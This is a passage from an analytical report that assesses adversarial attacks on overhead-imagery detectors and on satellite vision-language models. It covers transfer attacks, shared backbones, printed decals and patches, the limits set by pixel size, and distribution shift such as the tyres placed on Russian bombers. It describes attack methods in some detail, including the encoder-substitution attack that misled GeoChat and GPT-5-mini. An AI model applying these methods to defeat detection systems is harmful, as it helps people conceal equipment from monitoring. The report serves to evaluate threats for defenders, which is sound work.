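The experiment's images also differ from satellite imagery. Each CIFAR-10 image has one object, whereas a satellite tile may have dozens of small vehicles or none. Zhang and colleagues had to train many models, so they chose a simple one that is much less accurate than publicly available CIFAR-10 models. It gets 27 percent of clean images wrong, and probably has many more images near its decision boundary, where a small change is enough to produce an error. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case, and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on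 the models it uses.

### Uneven transfer in aerial scenes

Transfer was much less uniform across models in a recent simulation of aerial images. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, optimised a 2 m × 2 m decal for vehicle roofs and inserted it into computer-generated scenes. They tested it on eleven models, seven for segmentation and four for detection. The attacker had full access to one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet. They used the other nine models to test transfer.

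Shrestha and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a model detected the vehicle in the clean image but failed to detect it with the decal. For comparison, they placed an unoptimised decal of the same size on the same vehicles. They call the difference between the two success rates the net success.

Decals in colours that a real printer could reproduce had a mean success rate of 0.775 over three optimisation runs against the segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101, which the attacker had no access to. The unoptimised decal had a success rate of 0.173, so optimisation added about 0.60. The same optimised decals had a success rate of 0.147 against SegFormer-B0, whose weights the attacker had, and 0.017 against SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family. In this experiment, the success rate depended more on which model the agency used than on what the attacker knew about it.

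DeepLabv3-R101 may be an unusual case, because Shrestha and colleagues describe the share of vehicles it found in the clean images as anomalous. The success rate counts only those vehicles. The evaluation also used only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, seen from many angles.

The attack's net success rate did not exceed 0.026 on any detector. It was about 0.02 on RetinaNet even though the attacker had the model's weights, so failure to transfer does not fully explain the poor results on detectors. These results are more encouraging for an agency that uses detectors than RAND's results on everyday photographs, but the two experiments differ in more than the model. RAND's attacker could alter the whole image, whereas the decal covered part of a roof and had to work on every vehicle from every angle.

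Knowing the target model did help in a direct comparison between two other segmentation models, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, which had the same decoder but different backbones (the part of a network that extracts patterns from the image). On ConvNeXt-T, a decal built on that model had a net success rate of 0.152, compared with 0.060 for one built on Swin-T. On Swin-T, the rates were 0.056 for a decal built on that model and 0.032 for one built on ConvNeXt-T. White-box access thus gave between 1.75 and 2.5 times the success of transfer, a larger advantage than on CIFAR-10, although each figure comes from a single run.

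Shrestha and colleagues' first white-box attack on Swin-T had a success rate of only 0.005. That result alone would have made Swin-T look immune, but they traced the failure to their optimisation procedure, and the corrected attack reached a success rate of 0.059.

Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, altered pixels to attack six models on four datasets. The models compare two images of the same place and label what has changed, a task close to the monitoring that NGA sought from companies in July 2026. White-box attacks, which have full access to a model, could severely corrupt its final labels, but here too, attacks transferred from one model to another were considerably less effective.

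### Shared public backbones

Many developers download a public backbone network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then train the final layers on overhead images. This saves labelling and computing, but an opponent can download the same backbone.

Bai and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with only the public backbone, without the victim's overhead images or list of classes. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to optimise a pattern that would drive twelve of the backbone's internal values far above normal while changing no pixel by more than 16/255. They then added the pattern to overhead images given to scene classifiers whose developers had retrained only the last layer or last few layers. On a dataset with 0.3 m pixels, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 14 percent. Across four classifiers, accuracy fell by an average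 of 76 percentage points on that dataset and 80 on another.

The pattern did less damage when the victim's backbone differed from the attacker's. Bai and colleagues report average accuracy drops of 48 and 60 points on the two datasets, but the individual results in their table average about 39 and 54. Using the lower figures, sharing a backbone added 26 to 37 points to the damage. This comparison may understate the effect of sharing a backbone, because the ResNet and VGG victims had also started from ImageNet weights. All the figures are drops from accuracy on clean images, so any strong noise might have caused part of each drop.

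Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, raise the same problem. They typically join a ready-made image encoder, which turns an image into a numerical summary, to a language model. Many use an encoder from CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions. GeoChat, an assistant for satellite images, is built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses a CLIP encoder.

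Fu and colleagues used five public CLIP encoders as substitutes. They altered a source image until the encoders gave it nearly the same numerical summary as a target image showing a different type of land. They then asked models not used in the attack to describe the altered image, and counted a success when a language model judged the description sufficiently similar to the one for the target image. With no attack, the success rate was zero.

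The rate rose to 72–75 percent on GeoChat and 71–73 percent on TeoChat, which answers questions about series of satellite images. On GPT-5-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model whose weights are not public, it was 50 percent in one test and 71 percent in another. A shared encoder may therefore help an attacker, but the attacker does not seem to need proof that the target has one.

Much of this success came from the attack method. In one test, an older method using a single CLIP encoder succeeded on GeoChat 5 percent of the time. With all five encoders it reached 30 percent, and the new method reached 72 percent. These gains required no additional knowledge of GeoChat. A study that finds weak transfer may therefore understate what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

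Public backbones probably make black-box attacks easier, especially when the developer leaves most of the downloaded weights unchanged. There is much less evidence for this in intelligence work than in scene labelling. Bai and colleagues and Fu and colleagues tested the labelling of whole scenes, not searches for small vehicles. Shrestha and colleagues' detectors had also started from public weights, but their decal barely affected even the detector used to design it, so that experiment can't show whether public weights make attacks easier. These studies also leave open whether attacks carry over between remote-sensing foundation models, which are large networks trained on overhead images for others to adapt.

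The most useful fact for an agency to conceal may be which public network its model started from. This could be hard to keep secret because contractors publish papers and advertise their methods. Even without knowing the network, an opponent could optimise one pattern against all the likely candidates, since the number of popular backbones is limited. Retraining more of the network on the agency's own images should make it differ more from the public version, but the agency would have to test how much retraining is enough.

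### Getting altered pixels into the system

Most of the strongest results above assume that the attacker can change the image after the sensor has recorded it. For a satellite image, that means getting into the operator's ground station, the processing software, the storage or the agency's own network. If the attacker adds a faint pattern before the software corrects the image for terrain and resizes it, the processing may blur the pattern away. To add it afterwards, the attacker needs access to a system closer to the model.

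An intruder who can alter stored images and detection results has simpler ways to hide a launcher than adding an adversarial pattern. They could copy bare ground over it, replace the image with one from the previous week, or delete the detection from the results. None of these requires knowledge of the model, and the first two would also fool an analyst, whereas an adversarial pattern leaves the launcher visible to anyone who opens the image.

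The pattern could still suit an intruder who wants to avoid an investigation, because an analyst who later finds the launcher will probably take the error for an ordinary miss by the software. Change detection is also vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found that altering one of the two images being compared could also corrupt the labels for the other, so an intruder who could not reach the newest image might be able to attack through an older one in the archive.

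Access to the file also lets the attacker design a pattern for one particular image. Shrestha and colleagues compared this approach with a general-purpose decal on 24 simulated overhead views, using SegFormer-B0. Decals optimised separately for each view, in printable colours, hid the vehicle in all 24, while the decal designed to work on many vehicles hid it in ten. An attacker without access to the computers has to use a general-purpose decal, because it must be fixed to the vehicle before the attacker knows what the image will look like.

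## Physical patterns seen from above

An opponent that cannot alter the image file has to put its pattern in the scene for the agency's camera to photograph. The third condition for an added vulnerability is that the pattern still works after it is photographed. Most researchers have tested this with adversarial patches, which are bounded patterns that an attacker prints or paints and places on or near a vehicle. The results conflict. Printed patches on car roofs cut a detector's score by 66 to 80 percent on one street, but had almost no effect on a Jeep in the Californian desert.

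### Designing for many views

A printed patch has to work in photographs that nobody has taken yet, so the attacker simulates many of them and searches for the pattern δ with the lowest average score:

F(δ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ s(R(δ, vᵢ))

Each vᵢ is one simulated view, with its own vehicle, background, camera height, camera angle and light. R draws the pattern onto the vehicle as it would appear in that view, including printing errors. The model's score for the vehicle is s, and N is the number of views. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

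A program searches for the pattern in small steps. At each step, it picks a view at random, shrinks, tilts and recolours the pattern to fit, runs the model, and calculates how changing each pixel of the pattern would alter the model's score. It then changes the pixels slightly and moves on to another view. Shrestha and colleagues took 3,000 such steps over 855 simulated images of seven vehicles, and tested the finished decal on 2,534 images of three other vehicles.

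Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added two penalties to the score. One rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce. The other rises when neighbouring dots differ sharply, since cameras blur fine speckle. The second penalty, which smooths the pattern, made a large difference even in digital tests with strips placed around a car. Patterns made without it lowered the detector's score by 33 percent, while those made with a moderate penalty lowered it by about 80 percent. A very strong penalty produced an almost uniform colour, which lowered the score by 47 percent.

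A pattern optimised for its average effect can still fail from some views. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's score for a vehicle to 0.1 in nine views but leaves it at 0.9 in a tenth, while another lowers it to 0.25 in all ten. The first has the better average, 0.18, but at a threshold of 0.4 the detector still finds the vehicle in one view, whereas the second pattern hides it in all ten. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier camouflage attacks on vehicle detectors in road scenes for this weakness. Their method searches for the views where the pattern works worst and trains against those. They report that it lowered average precision by about 6 percent more than the best earlier methods in both digital and physical tests. Overhead patches might improve in the same way, so weak results from older methods do not show the limit of what a skilled opponent could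 achieve.

A decal made to work from every view is much less effective than one made for a single view. In the comparison on 24 simulated views, Shrestha and colleagues also measured where the damage occurred. With printable colours, the single-view decals erased 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels in places the decal did not cover, while the general-purpose decal erased 3 percent. With unrestricted colours, the figures were 47 and 6.5 percent.

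A decal made for one view can exploit the exact shadows, background and pixel positions in that image. When a decal is optimised over many views, most of these image-specific effects cancel out. For example, if brightening one corner lowers the score by 0.3 in one view and raises it by 0.3 in another, the average does not change, so the optimiser does not brighten it. The changes that remain help in almost every view, and in this experiment they mainly suppressed the part of the vehicle under the decal. A general-purpose pattern did little better on the images used to design it than on unfamiliar vehicles, so unfamiliarity was not the main obstacle.

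The single-view results are an upper limit rather than a realistic attack, because Shrestha and colleagues fitted each decal to the image they tested it on and made no allowance for printing. A real opponent might still do better than the general-purpose decal. Satellite orbits are predictable, so someone hiding a parked aircraft could design a decal for one site, one hour of the day and a narrow range of angles. None of the printed tests below used a decal designed this way.

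### What printing, angle and light take away

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found that the printed colours were about 46 percent less saturated than those requested. They then restricted the optimiser to colours the printer could produce. This did not always weaken the attack. Over three runs of each kind, the printable decals were clearly stronger against three of six conventional segmentation models and weaker against two of four detectors. The particular hues seemed to matter more than the saturation. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation had success rates of 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136 against the same model.

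Other practical limits reduced the success rate more. A 1.2 m decal had a success rate of 0.042 on SegFormer-B0 when the optimiser could set every dot freely. The rate fell to 0.001 when the pattern had to omit fine detail, keep its colours smooth and printable, and stay close to the design of an ordinary cargo marking.

Camera angle strongly affected the attack's success. A square decal on a roof looks square from directly above, but at 60 degrees from the vertical it looks half as deep. In the simulation, the success rate of a 2 m decal against SegFormer-B0 was 0.289 within 10 degrees of the vertical, 0.172 between 20 and 30 degrees, and zero beyond 60. Part of this decline may be because the decal was optimised only on views within 8 degrees of the vertical. Lighting had a smaller effect, with success rates from 0.108 in the evening to 0.174 in the morning, all in clear weather.

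Woo and Lee also trained patches on images with simulated rain, fog and snow, and concluded that this did not help. Patches trained with weather usually lowered the detector's confidence less, which supports that conclusion, but they also left a lower mean average precision (mAP) in all six comparisons, which contradicts it. For a roof patch on unaltered images, mAP was 4.10 percent with weather training and 5.98 percent without it. mAP is probably the better guide because an agency cares about what its detector finds, so an attacker would probably benefit from weather training.

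### How many pixels a pattern fills

No optimisation can recover detail that the camera does not record. The number of pixels across a pattern is its width divided by the ground sample distance. For a pattern 2 m wide:

| Ground sample distance | Example | Pixels across | Pixels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 m | Simulated drone at 20 m | 71 | about 5,100 |
| 0.056 m | The same drone at 40 m | 36 | about 1,280 |
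| 0.15 m | Aerial images in Cars Overhead With Context | 13 | about 180 |
| 0.3 m | Satellite images in xView | 6.7 | about 44 |

Shrestha and colleagues' decal has 256 by 256 dots. Each pixel averages about 51 dots into one colour at 0.056 m per pixel, and nearly 1,500 at 0.3 m. A pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels, so a satellite with 0.3 m pixels could record at most three pairs across the decal.

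The linear model from the discussion of digital attacks illustrates the effect of this loss. In that example, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each moved the score by 2.0, enough to hide an aircraft. Someone with paint controls fewer pixels but can change each one much more, say by 0.5, from mid-grey to black or white. With an average weight of 0.01, painting 1,280 pixels could move the score by 6.4, while painting 44 could move it by only 0.22. The possible change in score is inversely proportional to the square of the ground sample distance.

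In the simulation, the decal lost most of its effect while the images were still much sharper than satellite resolution. In views from nearly overhead, its success rate on SegFormer-B0 was 0.691 when the camera was 19 to 30 m up and the decal spanned about 47 to 75 pixels. The rate fell to 0.182 between 30 and 40 m, 0.067 between 40 and 50 m, and 0.036 between 50 and 63 m, where the decal still spanned at least 22 pixels. Each rate comes from 55 to 68 images of no more than three vehicles, so the exact values are uncertain, but the decline with height is clear.

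### Flights over cars

In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020), den Hollander and colleagues optimised patches to conceal vehicles from an aerial detector. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the study found that the patches became less effective as the camera moved further away. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du and colleagues made patches, installed them on and near cars outdoors, and reported that the attack also worked in the physical world.

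Woo and Lee give detailed numbers for printed patches, but the caption above those numbers cites Du and colleagues. The two papers may therefore describe the same flights, so counting them as two independent successes would be unsafe.

The attack targeted YOLOv3, a widely used detector that Woo and Lee tuned on the Cars Overhead With Context dataset. The attacker had access to the detector's weights. One design was a printed roof patch measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m, the size of an A0 poster. The other used strips 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide on the ground around the car. Cameras filmed three cars from about 40 m above a side street and from a drone about 60 m above a car park. The 7,351 frames included parked and moving cars, in sun and shade.

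Woo and Lee measured the detector's average score for a car with the patch as a fraction of its average score without one. For roof patches, this ratio was between 0.197 and 0.343 on the side street. In the car park, it was 0.208 in shade, and 0.509 and 0.746 in two sets of frames taken in sun. If the detector scores an unpatched car at 0.95 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.343 would lower the score to 0.33 and remove the detection box. A ratio of 0.746 would lower it only to 0.71, so the car would still be detected. These results are averages and don't include a count of how many cars lost their boxes.

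Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results. The strips around the car do show such a gap. They were the best design in digital tests, where they reduced the score to about 0.14 of its original value, but the printed strips reduced it only to 0.429 and 0.748. Their effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which changes with a small placement error or a different angle. The roof patch, which moves with the car, reduced the score to about 0.27 of its original value in digital tests and had much the same effect when printed and tested on the side street.

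At 0.3 m per pixel, the same roof patch would cover about four by three pixels, and each strip would be narrower than a pixel.

### The Jeep in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Their paper and the RAND report by Zhang and colleagues appear to describe the same experiment. A drone, mostly at 400 ft (122 m), filmed a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in the Californian desert. The researchers fixed patches up to 4 ft (1.2 m) square to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

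The researchers targeted versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector. They had tuned three of them on xView satellite images, on Cars Overhead With Context, and on RAND's earlier drone images of a Humvee. They designed each patch with full knowledge of one model, then ran every model on the footage.

Zhang and colleagues write that digital versions of the attack reduced detection rates to nearly zero on all three models. Hartnett and colleagues' results are less clear-cut. On the Humvee images, the smaller patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14 and the larger one to 0.02, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. The model still drew boxes on the Humvee, but it ranked false boxes above them. On the aerial car images, the larger patch cut recall from 0.62 to 0.01. The satellite model's collapse is weak evidence because its mAP was only 0.05 on clean images.

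The printed patches did much less. In the RAND report, they disturbed the models only while the drone was below about 100 ft. Even at 100 ft, the example images show the detector drawing two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, which would be unlikely to stop an analyst from finding it. Hartnett and colleagues say they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible if the patches were not meant to split boxes.

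Hartnett and colleagues checked whether they had made a mistake. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector drew false boxes on them, so the prints themselves worked. The patches also worked when the researchers inserted them digitally into the desert footage. They suspected a problem of scale, and in a further digital test the effect disappeared when they shrank a patch to 89.5 percent of its original size.

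Such fragility is not surprising given how they made the patches. They varied the simulated views during optimisation for only one patch, although their attack method was designed for such variation. They trained that patch, which was for the satellite model, at sizes from half to double, and it did no better. But those sizes may still have been too large. The optimiser made the patches 160 or 320 pixels wide. If the drone's camera had a field of view like that of Shrestha and colleagues' simulated one, a 4 ft patch would have spanned about 43 pixels at 100 ft and 11 at 400 ft, both well under half of 160.

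The attack was also poorly suited to hiding a vehicle, because these patches work mainly by attracting false bounding boxes and drawing detections away from other objects. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that putting a patch on the Jeep made little practical sense as concealment, since a working patch would have marked the Jeep's position with new detections. They used the Jeep to move the patch past many different backgrounds.

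### Decals on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal and tested it on two die-cast model vehicles. A one-fiftieth scale model photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance fills the same number of pixels as the real vehicle. Using models makes the test cheap but leaves out atmospheric haze, aircraft motion and the surfaces of a full-size vehicle.

They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, and ran them through RetinaNet, the detector whose weights they had used to design the decal. In 21 pairs, the equivalent camera height was within the simulated range of about 21 to 49 m, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the decal. The decal succeeded only in a closer view, outside that range, where the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356.

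The decal could still work occasionally, even though it failed in all 21 pairs. If each pair were an independent trial with success rate p, the chance of 21 failures would be (1 − p)²¹. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.133, which Shrestha and colleagues give as the upper bound on the success rate. Their simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead. At that rate, 21 failures would happen about one time in 15, so the printed test does not contradict the simulation.

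The bound is probably too tight because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each position once would raise the bound to about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need on the order of 100 pairs.

The experiment also tested the decal on detectors, where it was least likely to work. In the simulation, it had worked far better on some segmentation models than on any detector. The researchers could not test segmentation in the experiment because SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough in only five of the 24 clean photographs.

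### Comparing with a plain patch

Any object on a car's roof covers part of the car and changes how it looks. To measure how much of an attack's effect comes from that alone, researchers can test a size-matched control, which is a plain, random or otherwise unoptimised patch of the same size. Without this control, they could mistake the effect of covering part of the car for the effect of the optimised pattern.

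Woo and Lee included random patches in their digital tests, as did Hartnett and colleagues. The last column shows how much of the fall in mAP a random patch alone would have caused.

| Digital test | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, optimised patch | Share of the fall from a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, roof | 56% | 20% | 6% | 72% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on three sides | 56% | 27% | 7% | 59% |
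| Woo and Lee, strips on two sides | 56% | 40% | 11% | 37% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, aerial cars, small patch | 45% | 40% | 19% | 19% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, aerial cars, large patch | 45% | 27% | 0% | 40% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, Humvee, small patch | 71% | 71% | 14% | 0% |

In Woo and Lee's table, a random patch on the roof cut mAP from 56.22 to 20.01 percent, nearly three quarters of the drop to 5.98 percent that the optimised patch caused. For the roof patch, this is evidence against their claim that the optimised patterns, rather than occlusion or placement, mainly caused the drop. The results for the detector's confidence support their claim better, since the random patch reduced confidence by 29 percent and the optimised patch reduced it by 73 percent.

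The same check reduces the apparent threat from Shrestha and colleagues' decal. On their four detectors, an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size accounted for 38 to 92 percent of the raw success rate. The measured benefit of optimisation also depends on the choice of control. On SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal hid the vehicle in 12.7 percent of cases, a plain grey square in 8.2 percent and the cargo marking in 0.1 percent. The optimised pattern therefore gained 12.6 percentage points over the cargo marking but only 4.5 over the grey square, which is what an opponent with a tarpaulin would use.

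Covering part of a vehicle can make it easier to find. The model often failed to fully outline one simulated vehicle, a box truck with a large, featureless roof. A grey square on the roof improved the outline in 96 percent of the images, and the optimised decal also improved it on average.

Woo and Lee compare cars carrying a printed optimised patch with cars carrying nothing, and their table includes no printed random patch as a control. In the digital test, a random roof patch left about 0.71 of the detector's score, so the optimised patch that left 0.746 in the car park may have done no more than a random one would. The side-street results, at 0.197 to 0.343, look too strong for a random patch to explain, but only a printed control could confirm this. Hartnett and colleagues did not print a random patch either, though they found almost no effect.

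None of the tests of printed patterns compared an optimised pattern with a plain panel of the same size, so whether the delivery condition is met remains unresolved even at drone height.

### Would a patch have to be the size of a football field?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, because the pattern would have to grow with viewing distance. Their drone was about 1,300 ft from the Jeep, which they compare with a surveillance aircraft about 820,000 ft (250 km) away.

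Distance is the wrong measure. The ground sample distance equals the distance to the scene multiplied by the width of a sensor pixel and divided by the focal length of the lens, so a longer lens offsets a longer distance. Shrestha and colleagues' simulated wide-angle camera had pixels 0.056 m wide from 40 m up. A satellite at 500 km with 0.3 m pixels is 12,500 times as far away, but its pixels are only about five times as wide. If patches had to grow in proportion to distance, a 2 m decal would become one 25 km across. (Distance still matters indirectly, because fine detail at long range requires a large telescope and the light passes through more haze.)

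The 2 m decal would have to be about 11 m wide to fill the same 36 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, and 14 to 22 m wide to fill the 47 to 75 pixels at which it worked best in the simulation. A square 11 m wide covers about 2 percent of an American football field with its end zones (about 5,350 square metres), and a square 22 m wide covers about 9 percent.

RAND's figure may come from the patch size its team used. A pattern 160 pixels wide at 0.3 m per pixel is 48 m wide on the ground, almost exactly the width of a football field. The researchers chose the 160-pixel width and did not show that a patch needs that many pixels.

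Their practical conclusion still partly holds after the correction. An 11 m square is too big for the roof of a car or a Jeep. A missile launcher 12 m long and 3 m wide could carry a pattern 40 pixels long but only 10 pixels wide. Large transport aircraft, ships and hangar roofs have room for patterns of 11 to 22 m, and some stay in one place for days, which gives an opponent time to paint them.

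These sizes are rough estimates of what an opponent would need, and they assume that a pattern works the same way when it and its target are several times larger. They also come from a segmentation model on which the decal worked. On RetinaNet, the optimised decal did barely better than the unoptimised one at every simulated height, so a larger pattern might not help against that type of detector. If aircraft imagery has finer resolution than satellite imagery, the required size falls in proportion, so at 0.1 m per pixel, 36 pixels is 3.6 m.

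### Why the printed tests disagree

| | Woo and Lee | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Three cars | One Jeep | Two die-cast models |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Camera height | About 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m | Equivalent of 21 to 49 m |
| What the optimiser did | Lowered the score for vehicles | Raised the detector's overall error | Lowered the response to vehicles |
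| Views used in design | Varied size, angle and colour | Fixed, with one exception | Simulated flights and printing |
| Printed control | None | None | None |
| Result with the printed patch | 0.20 to 0.75 of the score left | Jeep still detected | No success in 21 pairs |

Camera height alone can't explain the results, because Shrestha and colleagues' decal failed at a lower height than the patches that worked on the side street. Neither Woo and Lee nor Hartnett and colleagues report the ground sample distance of their footage, so a reader can't tell how many pixels each patch filled.

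The detector probably explains part of the difference. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and the version that Woo and Lee attacked had an mAP of only 56 percent on clean images. A random patch removed much of that, which suggests that the detector was easy to disturb. Shrestha and colleagues' detectors resisted the decal in simulation too, and one of them, YOLOv8n, is a later model from the same family. The studies also measure success differently. A fall in the average score from 0.95 to 0.60 would look substantial in Woo and Lee's figures, but Shrestha and colleagues would count it as a failed attack if the detector still found the vehicle.

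Hartnett and colleagues' negative result is the weakest evidence of a limit on what these attacks can do, because they gave the attack little of the training it needed for varying views and used a method that attracts detections. It better shows how much can go wrong when a competent team with a modest budget tries a published attack outdoors. An opponent's engineers would face the same problems, and without the target model's weights or footage they could not directly check whether they had solved them.

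Printed patches are a plausible threat to some detectors at drone height when the attacker has the model's weights. There is much less reason to expect them to work against a model the attacker has never seen, because no printed test here clearly succeeded without the weights, and even digital patches transferred unevenly between models.

In these experiments, nobody photographed a printed or painted pattern from orbit, and the RAND work used satellite images only for training and digital tests. A satellite image differs from drone video in more than pixel size. Software corrects it for terrain, resamples it and often sharpens it before a detector runs. Satellites also usually record colour in pixels about four times as wide as their panchromatic ones. In an image with 0.3 m detail, the colours of a 2 m pattern would come from fewer than two pixels in each direction.

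## Ordinary disguise, decoys and unfamiliar scenes

An opponent that cannot get an optimised pattern in front of a satellite may still be able to fool a neural network, because networks make more mistakes on images that differ from their training images. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. A few rows of old tyres might make a bomber look unlike any bomber in the training set. The fourth condition for an added vulnerability is that an attack is cheaper or more effective than ordinary concealment. Tyres could meet this condition if using them to hide an aircraft from the network costs less than hiding it from an analyst.

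### How scenes become unfamiliar

An aircraft detector trained on summer images of airfields in Europe and North America might do badly on a red-earth airstrip in the Sahel, or on the original airfields in January, when snow covers the aprons and the low sun lengthens shadows. It might also do badly on images from a new satellite with coarser pixels or different bands of light, or from a camera pointed sideways, which shows tail fins and fuselages where the training images showed wings. If an opponent introduces a new type of aircraft, the detector might miss it because it appears in none of the training images.

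Training reduces the network's error on the training images, so the network can learn to rely on any pattern in them, even a coincidental one. If nearly all the bombers stood on pale concrete, part of the score for "bomber" may come from the concrete. The network may then miss a bomber on grass, which an analyst who had only seen bombers on concrete would probably still recognise.

### Measured losses

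fMoW-WILDS, a test built from the Functional Map of the World collection, provides an early measurement for satellite images. A classifier must assign each image to one of 62 kinds of land or building use. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes the familiar images as dating from 2002 to 2013 and the 22,108 test images as dating from 2016 to 2018. Researchers often score a classifier by its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it classifies worst, generally Africa.

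*WILDS* (2020) tested a standard classifier on images taken later than its training images, and it got 32.3 percent right in its worst region. To check whether the later images were just harder, the paper also tested a classifier trained on a mix of earlier and later images, which got 48.6 percent right in its worst region. The shift from earlier to later images therefore lowered worst-region accuracy by about 16 percentage points, or a third.

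A developer who held back some images from the training years for testing would have missed much of this weakness, including the problem in Africa, because the gap between regions did not appear in images from those years. The developer could not have predicted the problem by counting the training images either, since Oceania had fewer than Africa.

Training methods designed for distribution shift have done little to improve accuracy in the worst-performing region. *WILDS* reports worst-region accuracies of 30.0 to 31.7 percent for three of them, slightly below standard training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, fitted a separate classifier to each year's images and gave more weight to the years that most resembled the new ones. Overall accuracy on the later images was 50.2 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for standard training. Worst-region accuracy rose only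 from 30.7 to 31.5 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. They used ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, so their results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) lists YOLOv8 among the modern detectors that still lose accuracy in new regions, and adds that existing test collections cannot separate the causes. If all of a collection's snowy images came from one satellite, for example, nobody could tell whether the snow or the sensor had caused a failure.

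Broader training data seems to help. *LEVIRDet* (2026) compares three versions of one detector on AOSD, an image collection outside their training sets. The versions trained on xView, DIOR and DOTA, three public collections of overhead images, had mAPs of 11.8, 28.3 and 37.0 percent. A different detector, trained on a very large collection with 159 object categories, scored 54.6 percent. Part of the spread probably comes from differences in how the collections define and label objects. Still, an agency with a large and varied archive should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar images than a university group with one public dataset.

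Networks trained on large general archives of satellite images lose accuracy too. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a crop-mapping model, tuned on American fields, across three continents. Its mean accuracy fell from 0.646 on American reference data to 0.402 on the data least similar to that reference. Crops change with climate and season far more than aircraft do, so a vehicle detector might lose less accuracy.

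A change of sensor can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a change of place. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) reports a substantial decline when test images include extra bands absent from training, and a much larger one when the training and test images have no bands in common. For radar, *CrossEarth-SAR* (2026) tested models on an unfamiliar region and an unfamiliar polarisation (the orientation of the radar wave). The best model scored 25.0 percent, where 100 percent would mean a perfect outline of every kind of land cover, though the score is low partly because the task itself is difficult.

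All these figures compare models with other models. Analysts also do worse in places they don't know, so a network adds a vulnerability only to the extent that its performance drops more than theirs.

### Using the gaps on purpose

An opponent cannot control its climate or the agency's satellites, and an agency that watches one country for years can collect training images of it in every season. But the opponent can change the appearance of its equipment overnight, and the agency will have no images of the new look until it is in use.

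Ordinary disguise requires no knowledge of the model. A new disguise is missing from every training set, including the secret ones, so keeping the model's weights secret doesn't protect against it. The opponent can also test the disguise fairly realistically by buying a commercial satellite image of its own airfield and running several public detectors on it. The hardest step with printed patterns was getting the camera to capture their fine detail, but a row of tyres along a wing is much coarser and therefore easier to capture.

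However, a detector may still find an unfamiliar object. In the patch experiments, the effect of a plain or random covering varied widely between tests. The opponent would probably have to try several disguises, and results on a public detector would only roughly indicate how well they would work against a secret one.

The agency could monitor for the shift itself. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested three open-source tools that raise an alert when incoming images differ from the training data. The tools differed in what they detected and in their speed, which matters on a drone with a small computer. The tests compared whole datasets, which differ from each other far more than a scene changes when an opponent disguises a few vehicles. Eight disguised bombers would affect only a handful of the thousands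 of tiles in a satellite scene, so a tool that compares whole batches of images could easily miss them.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, a satellite photographed car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Russian bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* identified at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers there with tyres on top.

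A year later, Schuyler Moore offered an explanation during a live-streamed discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Business Insider quotes her as calling a picture of a plane from above the "classic unclassified example". With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" it as a plane. The Defense Post (2024) reported nearly the same words on 18 September.

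Moore almost certainly made the remark, but it was about models in general, and the press reports give no model, test images or miss rate to support it. They also went further than her quoted words. The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* says that the US military "confirms" Russia's purpose. Moore's command does not cover Russia, and her job qualifies her to speak about computer vision more than about Russian intentions.

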